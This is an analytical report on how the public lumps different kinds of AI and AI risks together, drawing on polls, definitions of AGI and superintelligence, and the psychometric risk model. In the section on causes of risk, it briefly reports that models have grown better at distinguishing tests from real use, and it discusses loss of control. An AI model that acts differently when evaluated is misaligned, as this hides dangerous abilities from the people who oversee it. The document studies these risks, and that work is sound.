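# How the public lumps different AI risks together, and what that does to policy

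## Kinds of AI, kinds of AI risk, and what it means to lump them together

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people ordinarily need intelligence to do, such as predicting, recommending, deciding and writing. Officials, engineers and journalists use the term for software that scores loan applications, chatbots such as ChatGPT, self-driving cars, and hypothetical machines that would outthink everyone alive. These technologies can do very different kinds of damage. Lumping means treating different AI systems, or different AI risks, as one thing, whether in thought, in judgement or in law. Governments respond to voters' fears at least some of the time, so if people hold the faults of one kind of AI against another, governments may guard against the wrong danger.

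In 2026 the US government lumped many kinds of AI together under the name "Super Intelligence". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to make this the official term in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the new term covers exactly what US law already classed as AI. That is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. Software that flags doubtful benefit claims is therefore now officially Super Intelligence, although the word already meant intelligence that surpasses human capabilities, as Walker noted in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026). Trump said he made the change because "artificial" makes the technology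 sound fake. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes another motive, to escape the bad reputation AI has gained from data centers, job worries and talk of catastrophe. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

### Four kinds of AI

Developers build narrow AI for one task or a small set of tasks. Banks, for example, use it to score loan applicants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as other examples. Narrow AI can still be powerful. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, though it can do nothing else.

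General-purpose AI is a model that can do many different tasks and that companies build many products on. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and a system is the finished product built around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

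Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, uses the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks as the standard. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI also signed an agreement with Microsoft under which AGI is reached only when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

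People disagree about whether AGI exists yet. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same as a personal view. Neither specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Even on a single test, Astra's result depended on the setup. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

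Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other families, and under the economic one the answer depended on missing data about how far AI replaces labor. The exact tally deserves little weight, because Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and newer models have made the evidence outdated. But the answer still depends on the definition, so people who cannot say whether ChatGPT is AGI are in much the same position as specialists, which is a reason to judge them less harshly.

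Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all domains. No known system qualifies. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaGo and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because each beats people in only one domain. By their standard, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times faster.

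### Why the line between narrow and general has blurred

In 2026 the distinction between narrow and general AI often fails in practice, because many products that do one thing now run on a general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that designs a customer service chatbot and runs it on another company's general-purpose system. Customers see a narrow tool for asking about a late parcel, but its mistakes may come from the underlying model, which may also be running inside a law firm's search tool and a school's marking software.

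A Canadian immigration case shows that the way an AI tool is classified can matter a great deal. Tusikov and Haggart report in *Policy Options* that the immigration department refused a woman's application for permanent residence because her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. A generative AI tool had made up the duties. The department's stated policy is that its tools summarize and produce documents, which it rates as low risk, and that they neither reject applications nor recommend rejection. But a false summary can still lead an official to reject an application. The system is also hard to classify as narrow or general, because it served one kind of decision in one department but relied on software that can write about any subject.

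Researchers are also inconsistent in how they classify AI systems. Genewein and colleagues treat AlphaFold as a single-domain system, whereas Bengio and colleagues list a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose levels of generality instead of two categories, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their complaint that an influential earlier scheme offered only "narrow" and "general". A scale is probably more accurate, but the two words are still useful if one asks both what job a product does and what model it runs on.

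### Four causes of AI risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and they divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A slightly different division is more useful for studying public worry and policy, because a wrong decision about someone's benefits and an AI system that escapes human control both count as malfunctions but need very different remedies.

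Error and bias come from a system that does its job badly or unfairly. *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes an 85-year-old American whose health insurer relied on software that predicted she would be ready to leave care in seventeen days. After seventeen days she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but the insurer stopped paying anyway. Australia's automated debt-recovery program, known as robodebt, wrongly flagged 450,000 people for welfare fraud, according to Tusikov and Haggart, and the government agreed to pay AU$475 million in compensation.

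People can misuse an AI system that works as intended to commit fraud or blackmail, make fake sexual images or hack. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent (a system that acts with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

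AI can cause job loss and other economic effects without malfunctioning or being misused. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists disagree about how these effects will develop. Bengio and colleagues group them with the worry that heavy reliance on AI weakens people's ability to think and choose for themselves, a worry that doesn't fit neatly under any of the four causes.

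Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. They also said that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Developers have released much stronger models since.

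The causes of AI risk do not correspond one-to-one with the kinds of AI. Both loan scorers and chatbots can make errors and show bias. The worry about AI escaping human control concerns advanced general-purpose systems and their successors, not loan scorers. Misuse is mostly a problem with general-purpose systems. A person can therefore lump the systems together but still distinguish the risks, or lump only the risks together.

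Psychologists use the term "risk perception" for how people judge a hazard and feel about it. Expected harm is estimated by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and adding up the results. The certain loss of ten lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing ten thousand have the same expected harm, but few people regard them the same way. People's perceptions also depend on whether anyone chose the risk, who can control it and who bears it. A difference between perceived risk and expected harm may come from a mistake or from a concern that the calculation leaves out.

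### Four senses of lumping

People who complain about lumping mean different things by it. Some mean lumping in language, or using one word for many technologies. Trump's order does this, and everyday talk of "AI" does it less dramatically. This kind of lumping is easy to demonstrate but proves little by itself. English speakers call both aspirin and heroin drugs without confusing them.

Lumping in worry is a pattern in which concerns about different AI risks rise and fall together. It is the easiest of the four to misread, because people can show this pattern and still tell the risks apart. Suppose three people rate their worry out of ten. Ann gives job loss 9 and loss of control 7, Ben gives them 6 and 4, and Carla gives them 3 and 1. The two worries are perfectly correlated, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation would see a single fear of AI. But all three people rate job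 loss two points higher, so a researcher who looked only at the averages, 6 and 4, would see a public that distinguishes between the risks. Both would be partly right. The correlation might come from confusion, from a general distrust of technology companies, or from some people, like Ann, tending to worry more than others.

Lumping in blame happens when people count one system's failure against others. Psychologists use the term "algorithmic transference" for the tendency to generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people. Whether the inference is reasonable depends on what the systems have in common. An error in a loan scorer is poor evidence about AlphaGo, but an error in one chatbot is decent evidence about another that runs on the same model.

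Lumping in law means applying one law or remedy to unlike risks. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Whatever its merits, that ban would not have helped the 85-year-old patient, just as auditing insurers' software for accuracy would not stop an AI that escaped human control. A statute can define AI broadly and still avoid this problem if it treats different uses differently.

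### Is lumping a mistake?

Narayanan and Kapoor think lumping different kinds of AI together is a serious mistake. They imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, bikes, buses and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When rockets improve, customers call the dealership to ask about faster models, and swindlers benefit from the confusion. They argue that a chatbot and a bank's loan software differ just as much in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. On this view, misplaced trust is as much of a problem as misplaced fear. Generative AI has made real progress, while software that claims to predict people's future conduct often does not work at all, and the shared name lets sellers of prediction software benefit from the reputation of chatbots. *AI Scams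 Are the Point*, a review of their book in The New Republic, makes the more political argument that the technology industry has taught people to use one term for pay-setting algorithms, welfare-fraud accusations and text generators, which makes all of them harder to criticize. If this is right, lawmakers who act on a general alarm about "AI" will restrict some systems needlessly and overlook others that are doing harm.

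The vehicles comparison is a thought experiment that assumes the confusion it illustrates, because its inhabitants have no other word. Real people can say "chatbot", "self-driving car" and "facial recognition", and those who hold that the public already tells AI risks apart can point to this. In their view, a person may accept the word "AI" from a pollster and still fear a wrong medical answer, a faked video and a rogue machine to quite different degrees. Representative Ted Lieu of California made a similar distinction in answer to Trump, when he predicted that Congress would call something "SI" only if it meant a frontier language model at or near superintelligence. But one congressman's view doesn't show what the public thinks. Whether the public does tell the risks apart has to be tested with surveys and experiments that ask about them one at a time. If it does, the explanation for any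 misdirected policy lies more with lobbyists, journalists or legislators than with confused voters.

Others would say that lumping is partly reasonable, because the systems share makers, models and weak oversight. Google DeepMind, for example, built AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and its researchers now write about the route to superintelligence. When products share a model, one flaw can appear in many of them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that it would be concerning if many companies used the same AI to decide whom to hire. On oversight, Tusikov and Haggart distinguish generative AI from decision-making algorithms, but find that public agencies fail with both in similar ways. Governments bring in the software to save money on staff, the remaining staff have too little time to check its output and tend to defer to it, and the people the agencies serve cannot reach anyone who knows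 their file.

This argument is hard to confine to AI. Tusikov and Haggart also bring up Phoenix, an ordinary Canadian payroll system that was supposed to save $70 million a year, but attempts to fix it have cost $4.34 billion. If careless automation is the common fault, then the category that deserves suspicion includes Phoenix and leaves out a chatbot that someone uses at home for recipes, and "AI" is the wrong name for it. Common ownership and shared models are better reasons for lumping, since they connect systems that really are AI. But a shared model, while a good reason to distrust two products at once, is a much weaker reason to put welfare software and superintelligence under the same rule.

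## What people have in mind when a poll asks about "AI"

Pollsters seldom ask about different kinds of AI separately. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023 and found that most concerned AI in general. In a typical example, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years, without saying what "AI" meant. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one.

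When a poll doesn't define "AI", respondents have to supply the meaning themselves. One thinks of ChatGPT, another of a robot in a film, and a third of the software that turned down their loan. The pollster then adds up their answers as if they were all about the same thing, so the results can lump different kinds of AI together even when the public doesn't. The published percentage doesn't show whether a person who answered "somewhat negative" weighed chatbots, job losses and military drones separately and averaged them, or thought only of fake videos.

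### What people count as AI

Zhang and Dafoe tested what people think "AI" covers in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published in 2019 in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*. Each respondent saw one of four terms, picked at random: artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics. Zhang and Dafoe deliberately left the terms undefined. They then listed ten technologies, all of which use AI or machine learning, and asked respondents to tick every one that used what their assigned term described.

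Of the people who saw "AI", more than half ticked technologies that move around or talk: social robots (64%), virtual assistants such as Siri (63%), driverless cars (56%), smart speakers (55%) and drones that need no human controller (54%). Fewer than half recognized Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or film and book recommendations from Netflix and Amazon as AI, though many respondents probably used these services every day.

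For nine of the ten technologies, the term people saw also affected how many of them ticked each one, according to the statistical tests in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. People who saw "automation" ticked about one more item than people who saw "AI", and people who saw "robotics" ticked about half an item fewer. Dreksler and colleagues cite this survey as finding little difference between "AI" and "robots" when people choose which applications use them, but they seem to have confused this question with another in the survey, on whether AI and robots need careful management.

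Some respondents left boxes blank out of carelessness. Of the people shown the term "robotics", only 68% ticked industrial robots and 62% social robots, even though both have "robot" in their names. Respondents who took unusually little or unusually long over the survey also ticked fewer items. The absolute percentages are therefore probably too low. But carelessness should lower the percentage for every item, so it can't easily explain why people ticked driverless cars so much more often than Google Search.

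Zhang and Dafoe suggest two other explanations. People may not know that a search engine uses AI, or they may be showing the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. The 2018 survey can't distinguish between these, but a later Pew test helps somewhat. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports on 11,004 American adults who answered six multiple-choice questions in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Each question offered four products or uses, one of which relied on AI, and a "not sure" option. In one question, the correct answer was a fitness tracker, and the other products were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a device that measures blood oxygen.

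| Everyday use of AI | Identified it correctly |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyze exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations from past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that recognize faces | 62% |
| Customized music playlists | 57% |
| Email spam filters | 51% |

Only 30% got all six right, and 31% got two or fewer. The heaviest internet users did best, though they should have done worst if familiarity made people stop seeing AI. Among people who are online almost constantly, 38% got everything right, against 6% of those who go online once a day or less. The gap by education was even larger, with 53% of people with postgraduate degrees getting a perfect score against 14% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Younger and better-educated people also tend to be online more, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of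 familiarity, but they fit ignorance better than the AI effect.

The two surveys can't be read as a trend because their question formats differed. Pew's respondents chose from four options, so they could work out the answer by elimination or guess and be right a quarter of the time, while Zhang and Dafoe's respondents could leave any box empty.

### What comes to mind first

A poll question that doesn't define AI depends mostly on what people think of unprompted, rather than what they would recognize as AI on a list. In the February 2026 survey, Pew asked for the first time what type of AI people think of first. The most common answer was chatbots (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%, with mentions of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or large language models (6%). Medicine was named by 1%, and driverless cars, which most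 people in the 2018 experiment had been willing to call AI, by less than half a percent. Pew lists no category for software that makes decisions about benefits, loans or parole, although some such answers may be among the 16% it coded as "other".

Generative AI is now what people most often picture, but chatbots, images and language models together add up to only 42%. A politician who cites the 40% who expect harm to society as a reason to regulate welfare software is citing people who mostly had other kinds of AI in mind.

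For a larger study, *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month through the online platform Prolific, collecting 12 months of data between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked each person to complete the phrase "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works, and said they were interested in people's thinking, not accuracy. To keep out answers written by chatbots, they disabled copying and pasting and dropped 276 responses that looked too much like ChatGPT's. Software grouped the remaining metaphors, about 11,800 in all, by similarity of meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 dominant metaphors.

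The most common metaphors for AI were a tool and a brain, with 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Less common ones included a child, a genie, a friend and a god. Only 0.5%, or 57 people, described AI as a thief. Someone who pictures a calculator and someone who pictures an all-knowing god seem unlikely to share an opinion about AI safety or regulation.

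People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score each metaphor for warmth, competence and human-likeness. Age, gender, race and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust between people. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the three scores another 6%. Nearly four-fifths remained unexplained, so a metaphor is only a partial guide to someone's attitude. The study also can't show whether the metaphor or the level of trust came first, since someone who already distrusts AI companies might choose "thief" for that reason. Participants gave their metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, which may have made the link stronger than usual.

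### Ipsos, Pew and a replication

Two polls in 2025 seemed to contradict each other about what Americans think of AI. Ipsos (2025), a market research company, asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Americans split almost evenly, with 42% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. A few months later, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reported that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

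The questions bring different things to mind. "Products and services" suggests things a person might buy or use, while "increased use in daily life" suggests a change that happens to everyone. They also call for different judgments, since Ipsos asked people to weigh pros and cons and Pew asked about feelings. The second difference probably matters a lot, because Ipsos got an answer closer to Pew's when it asked about feelings too. In the same survey, 64% of its American respondents said that AI products and services made them nervous, and 38% said that they made them excited. People can be nervous about something and still think it worthwhile.

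On October 30, 2025, the survey firm Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that most had thought of generative tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured a futuristic AI unlike anything they used.

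Answers differed more sharply depending on whether people had considered effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance. Among the 64% who reasoned only from their own use, 62% agreed that benefits outweighed drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The overall result, 50% to 20%, is roughly the average of the two groups weighted by size, so it can change even if neither group changes its mind. If the share who considered society rose from 36% to 60% and both groups answered as before, overall agreement would fall to about 43%.

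The study is small, and Second Raven overstates its findings. The firm describes the two groups as giving nearly opposite answers, but the roughly 180 people who considered society were close to evenly divided. With so few people, a gap of eight points could easily be chance. The gap between 62% and 31% is much too big to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had answered, so someone who dislikes AI may have mentioned unemployment to justify a view they already held. The firm also did not reproduce the Ipsos result, since only 20% of its respondents disagreed, half the Ipsos figure. It recommends AI-assisted interviews like its own as part of the remedy for bad polling, so it has an interest in finding that ordinary polls fall short.

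Surveys that asked the same people about both give better evidence for the distinction itself. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative impact on themselves and 23% a positive one. Across Ipsos's 30 countries, more people thought AI would make their own job better than worse (38% to 16%), while slightly more thought it would make their country's job market worse than better (35% to 31%). People are gloomier about AI's effects on others than on themselves. But in Pew's data, more Americans expect a negative impact than a positive one even on themselves, which doesn't fit Second Raven's picture of contented users and worried citizens.

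### Asking about something in particular

People can judge the same software differently depending on what it is called. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 397 and 622 people. In the first, participants answered questions about qualities such as complexity for ten terms that researchers have applied to decision-making software, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". The second changed only the term used in short stories about software that hires staff or schedules shifts. The label affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. If the same is true of polls, a survey about "algorithms" and a survey about "AI" measure different opinions.

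The label doesn't always matter. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans whether AI, robots, or both need careful management, 82% agreed, and the choice of words made no detectable difference. That may be because almost everybody thinks powerful technologies need careful management, whichever one they have in mind.

Answers change more when a poll names a specific use of AI, and a single figure for "AI" can't predict those differences. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, yet Pew found that many want it to play at least a small role in analyzing scientific and financial data, while majorities want it to play no role in advising people about their faith or judging whether two people could fall in love. In Ipsos's 30-country survey, only 28% were uncomfortable with AI producing online search results, while people were most uncomfortable with its use in political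 advertising, news writing and screening job applicants.

Naming a more powerful kind of AI has a smaller effect on support. Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether they supported developing AI, and then whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outdo the typical person at almost every economically useful task. Average support for high-level machine intelligence was about a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale. The two answers had a correlation of 0.61, so people who favored one tended to favor the other. This resembles the case of Ann, Ben and Carla, who worried to different degrees overall but ranked the risks the same way.

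Pollsters can also keep the word "AI" and define it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) defined terms such as "robots/AIs" and "large language models" at the start of the survey and again on every page where they appeared. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) also showed its 200 participants pictures of chatbots and robots. Definitions give everyone the same starting point, but they can bias the answers, since a definition illustrated with disease diagnosis will probably win more support than one illustrated with face recognition. Zhang and Dafoe gave each respondent five examples drawn at random from a list of 14, so that no single example would skew the overall result. With that definition, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it.

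It is less clear how much a definition changes people's answers. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) warns that people who worry about AI making decisions may be imagining an autonomous general intelligence rather than the statistical models in use, and it calls for studies that vary the definition systematically. Pew incidentally made one such change when it revised its question about how much people had heard of AI. Until 2025, the question began with a line explaining that AI learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech. Pew dropped the line in 2026, and the share who had heard a lot went from 47% to 48%. But that question measures awareness, and a definition might matter more for fear.

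A well-made question would specify the system, what it does, who uses it and on whom, and whether a person checks the result. It would also specify whose interests to consider, over what period, and what to compare the system with. A question about welfare software might read: "Your state uses a computer program to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. An official reviews each one before any payment stops. Compared with officials choosing claims on their own, would this make the system fairer, less fair, or about the same?" Pew has done something similar for household gadgets. It asked people whether they had a doorbell, explained that some doorbells use AI to recognize a person or package, and then asked whether theirs did.

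Such questions take up survey space, and they can't show how people react to the word "AI" in a headline or a campaign speech. The general question can, which is a good reason to keep it. But its trend is hard to interpret even when the wording stays the same. Pew's measure of concern rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, and ChatGPT was released in between. Some Americans probably grew more worried about the same technologies, while others may have started answering about a different one.

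## Dread and unfamiliarity: the psychometric model applied to AI

People who have a particular kind of AI in mind rarely judge its danger by estimating expected harm. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge risk mostly with the psychometric model, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings. The two best-known dimensions are dread risk, which covers hazards that are feared, uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal, and unknown risk, which covers hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood or delayed in their effects. The model should help predict which kinds of AI people will want governments to restrict, and it suggests how fear of one kind of AI could spread to another.

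The psychometric method began as a reply to Chauncey Starr, who tried in 1969 to work out from statistics how much risk people accept. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. His approach assumed that society had already struck about the right balance between risk and benefit. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount how doubts about such assumptions led them and their colleagues to ask people about risk directly.

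### From ratings to a map

In psychometric studies, researchers start by choosing the hazards. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, a list of 30 activities and technologies, from handguns and surgery to bicycles and food coloring. Participants gave 10 to the one they thought least risky and scored the others against it, so a hazard that seemed five times as risky got 50. They also gave a number for how far society should reduce each risk. A number above 1 meant society should take serious action, such as passing a law, and a number below 1 meant the risk could grow before society had to act.

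Participants then rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well scientists and the people exposed understand it, whether those people can control it, and how new it is. They also covered whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

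Next, the researchers average each hazard's ratings across all participants. This leaves a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale, in which no individual appears. Many of the columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people call voluntary, for instance, also tend to be ones they call controllable and well understood. Factor analysis exploits this overlap by finding a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of the table. With two factors, the equation is:

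rating of hazard *i* on scale *j* ≈ *a*ⱼ × *D*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ × *U*ᵢ

Here the rating is how many standard deviations the hazard is above or below the average on that scale. *D* and *U* are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and the loadings *a* and *b* show how closely the scale follows each factor. If a scale for uncontrollability has a loading of 0.8 on *D* and 0 on *U*, a hazard 2 standard deviations above average on *D* should be about 1.6 above average on uncontrollability. Researchers name the factors themselves, based on which scales load heavily on each one, and this is how they arrived at "dread" and "unknown".

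The best-known map, in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), plots 81 hazards by dread and unknown risk, based on ratings of 18 characteristics. Bicycles and power mowers score low on both dimensions. Microwave ovens and water chlorination score high on unknown risk but low on dread, while nerve gas and large dams score high on dread but low on unknown risk. Genetic engineering and nuclear reactors score high on both.

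The map depends partly on what researchers choose to ask. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that when Earle and Lindell let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody mentioned future generations, although people express that concern when asked about it in a questionnaire. An AI questionnaire with a scale for catastrophe could likewise lead people who had been thinking about chatbots to think about catastrophe.

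### Dread and the wish for regulation

Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people think it is, the more they want the risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they want. In ratings of the 30 hazards by 95 laypeople, average perceived risk correlated with dread (0.68), with how likely a mishap was to be fatal (0.71) and with the wish to reduce the risk (0.81). It had almost no correlation with voluntariness (−0.05), which Starr thought decisive, or with controllability or familiarity.

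Unfamiliarity alone therefore probably doesn't make people want a law, though it does make them more likely to see a small accident as a warning of worse to come. If the same holds for AI, demands to regulate a new AI product should depend more on whether people can imagine it killing someone than on how strange it is.

People probably want dreaded hazards regulated partly because they can do little about them on their own. A nervous cyclist can buy a helmet or take the bus. Someone who lives below a dam can't inspect the concrete, so their only protection is an authority that makes the owner do it. If this explanation is right, wanting regulation is a sensible response to a lack of control, even if the chance of disaster is small.

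Experts' risk ratings followed estimates of yearly deaths much more closely than the public's did, and some disagreements between the two groups may arise because they mean different things by "risk". Of the 30 hazards, experts ranked X-rays 7th, while members of the League of Women Voters ranked them 22nd.

### Why risky technologies also look useless

Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported in 1994 that when people think a technology is risky, they usually think it less beneficial too. In reality, high risk and high benefit often go together, since people seldom keep using something that is both dangerous and useless. Psychologists explain the finding with the affect heuristic, the idea that people base both judgments on an overall good or bad feeling about the technology. A person who feels uneasy about AI would then rate a medical AI tool as both more dangerous and less useful than someone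 who feels fine about it, even if both knew the same facts.

Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which Tiemann and Tiemann sorted people by how they related risk to benefit. "Polarized" people saw beneficial activities as safe and risky ones as useless, while "trade-off" people saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Across hazards, the early studies found little systematic relationship between average risk and average benefit.

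*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the opinions about AI of 1,100 German adults with those of 119 academics who work on AI, most of them German. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 one-line scenarios for the next ten years, such as AI promoting innovation, driving cars by itself or destroying humanity. They rated each scenario on six-point scales for likelihood, risk to themselves, benefit and overall value, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

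The public gave the scenarios an average of 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, while the academics gave them 19 and 15. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Among the academics the correlation was only −0.30, so they seem more willing to call AI both risky and useful. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, also found a weaker correlation, −0.31, between the social risk and the social value that 290 members of the public, mostly young Europeans, saw in AI.

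Brauner and colleagues also calculated how much perceived risk and perceived benefit count in a person's overall view of AI. Benefit counted for more among both the public and academics. The weights were 0.70 for benefit and −0.36 for risk among the public, and 0.62 and −0.20 among academics. The researchers concluded that experts care less about risk when they judge AI.

That conclusion holds in only one of their two analyses. When they compared scenarios instead of people, risk had almost the same weight for the academics (−0.48) as for the public (−0.50), and the main difference was that the academics gave more weight to benefit. The academic sample is also weak for this purpose, because about 25 academics rated each scenario and more than half of the 119 described their knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed, below "expert".

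The weights people give to risk and benefit probably vary by country too. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, gave the same scenarios to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The Chinese participants weighted risk and benefit almost equally (−0.46 and 0.48), while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. Both samples were small and made up of people who were easy to recruit, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

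*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier article on the German public, reported no significant relation between the value people assigned to a scenario and how likely they thought it was. Respondents were told to assume that the scenario came true when they rated its value, so this result doesn't show that people ignore probability.

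These results are consistent with the affect heuristic but don't prove it. A scenario in which AI destroys humanity is harmful and useless by any standard, so including it will produce a negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit even among people who weigh the two carefully. Stronger evidence would come from experiments in which researchers tell people only about a system's benefits and then check whether their estimates of its risks fall.

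### Four AI hazards on the two axes

Brauner and colleagues describe their work as an application of the psychometric model, but they didn't ask about dread, control or novelty. Their data show how risky and how useful people think an AI scenario is, so its place on Slovic's map has to be inferred.

The table below pairs each of four AI hazards with the closest scenario that the German public rated. The risk and benefit ratings are data, but the positions on dread and unknown risk are inferences from the characteristics that make up each dimension.

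| AI hazard | Closest scenario | Risk (data) | Benefit (data) | Dread (inferred) | Unknown (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased scoring | AI decides who gets an important loan | 42 | −13 | Low to medium | High |
| Deepfake fraud | Criminals misuse AI | 68 | −27 | Low to medium | Medium |
| Self-driving crashes | AI drives cars by itself | 36 | 22 | Medium | Low to medium |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer control AI | 57 | −24 | Very high | Very high |

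Biased scoring by software is involuntary, unfair and hard for an applicant to prevent, which raises its dread score, but it doesn't kill many people at once. It should score high on unknown risk because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. Deepfake fraud, in which criminals use realistic fake audio or video to steal money, also harms people one at a time and seldom kills them. The technique is new and hard to spot, though victims generally understand fraud.

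A self-driving car can kill, and its passengers have no control over it, but a crash usually kills few people and is easy to observe. Loss of control over AI has almost every trait on the dread side of the map, including catastrophe, involuntary exposure and danger to future generations. The risk is also new, its effects are delayed, and scientists understand it poorly.

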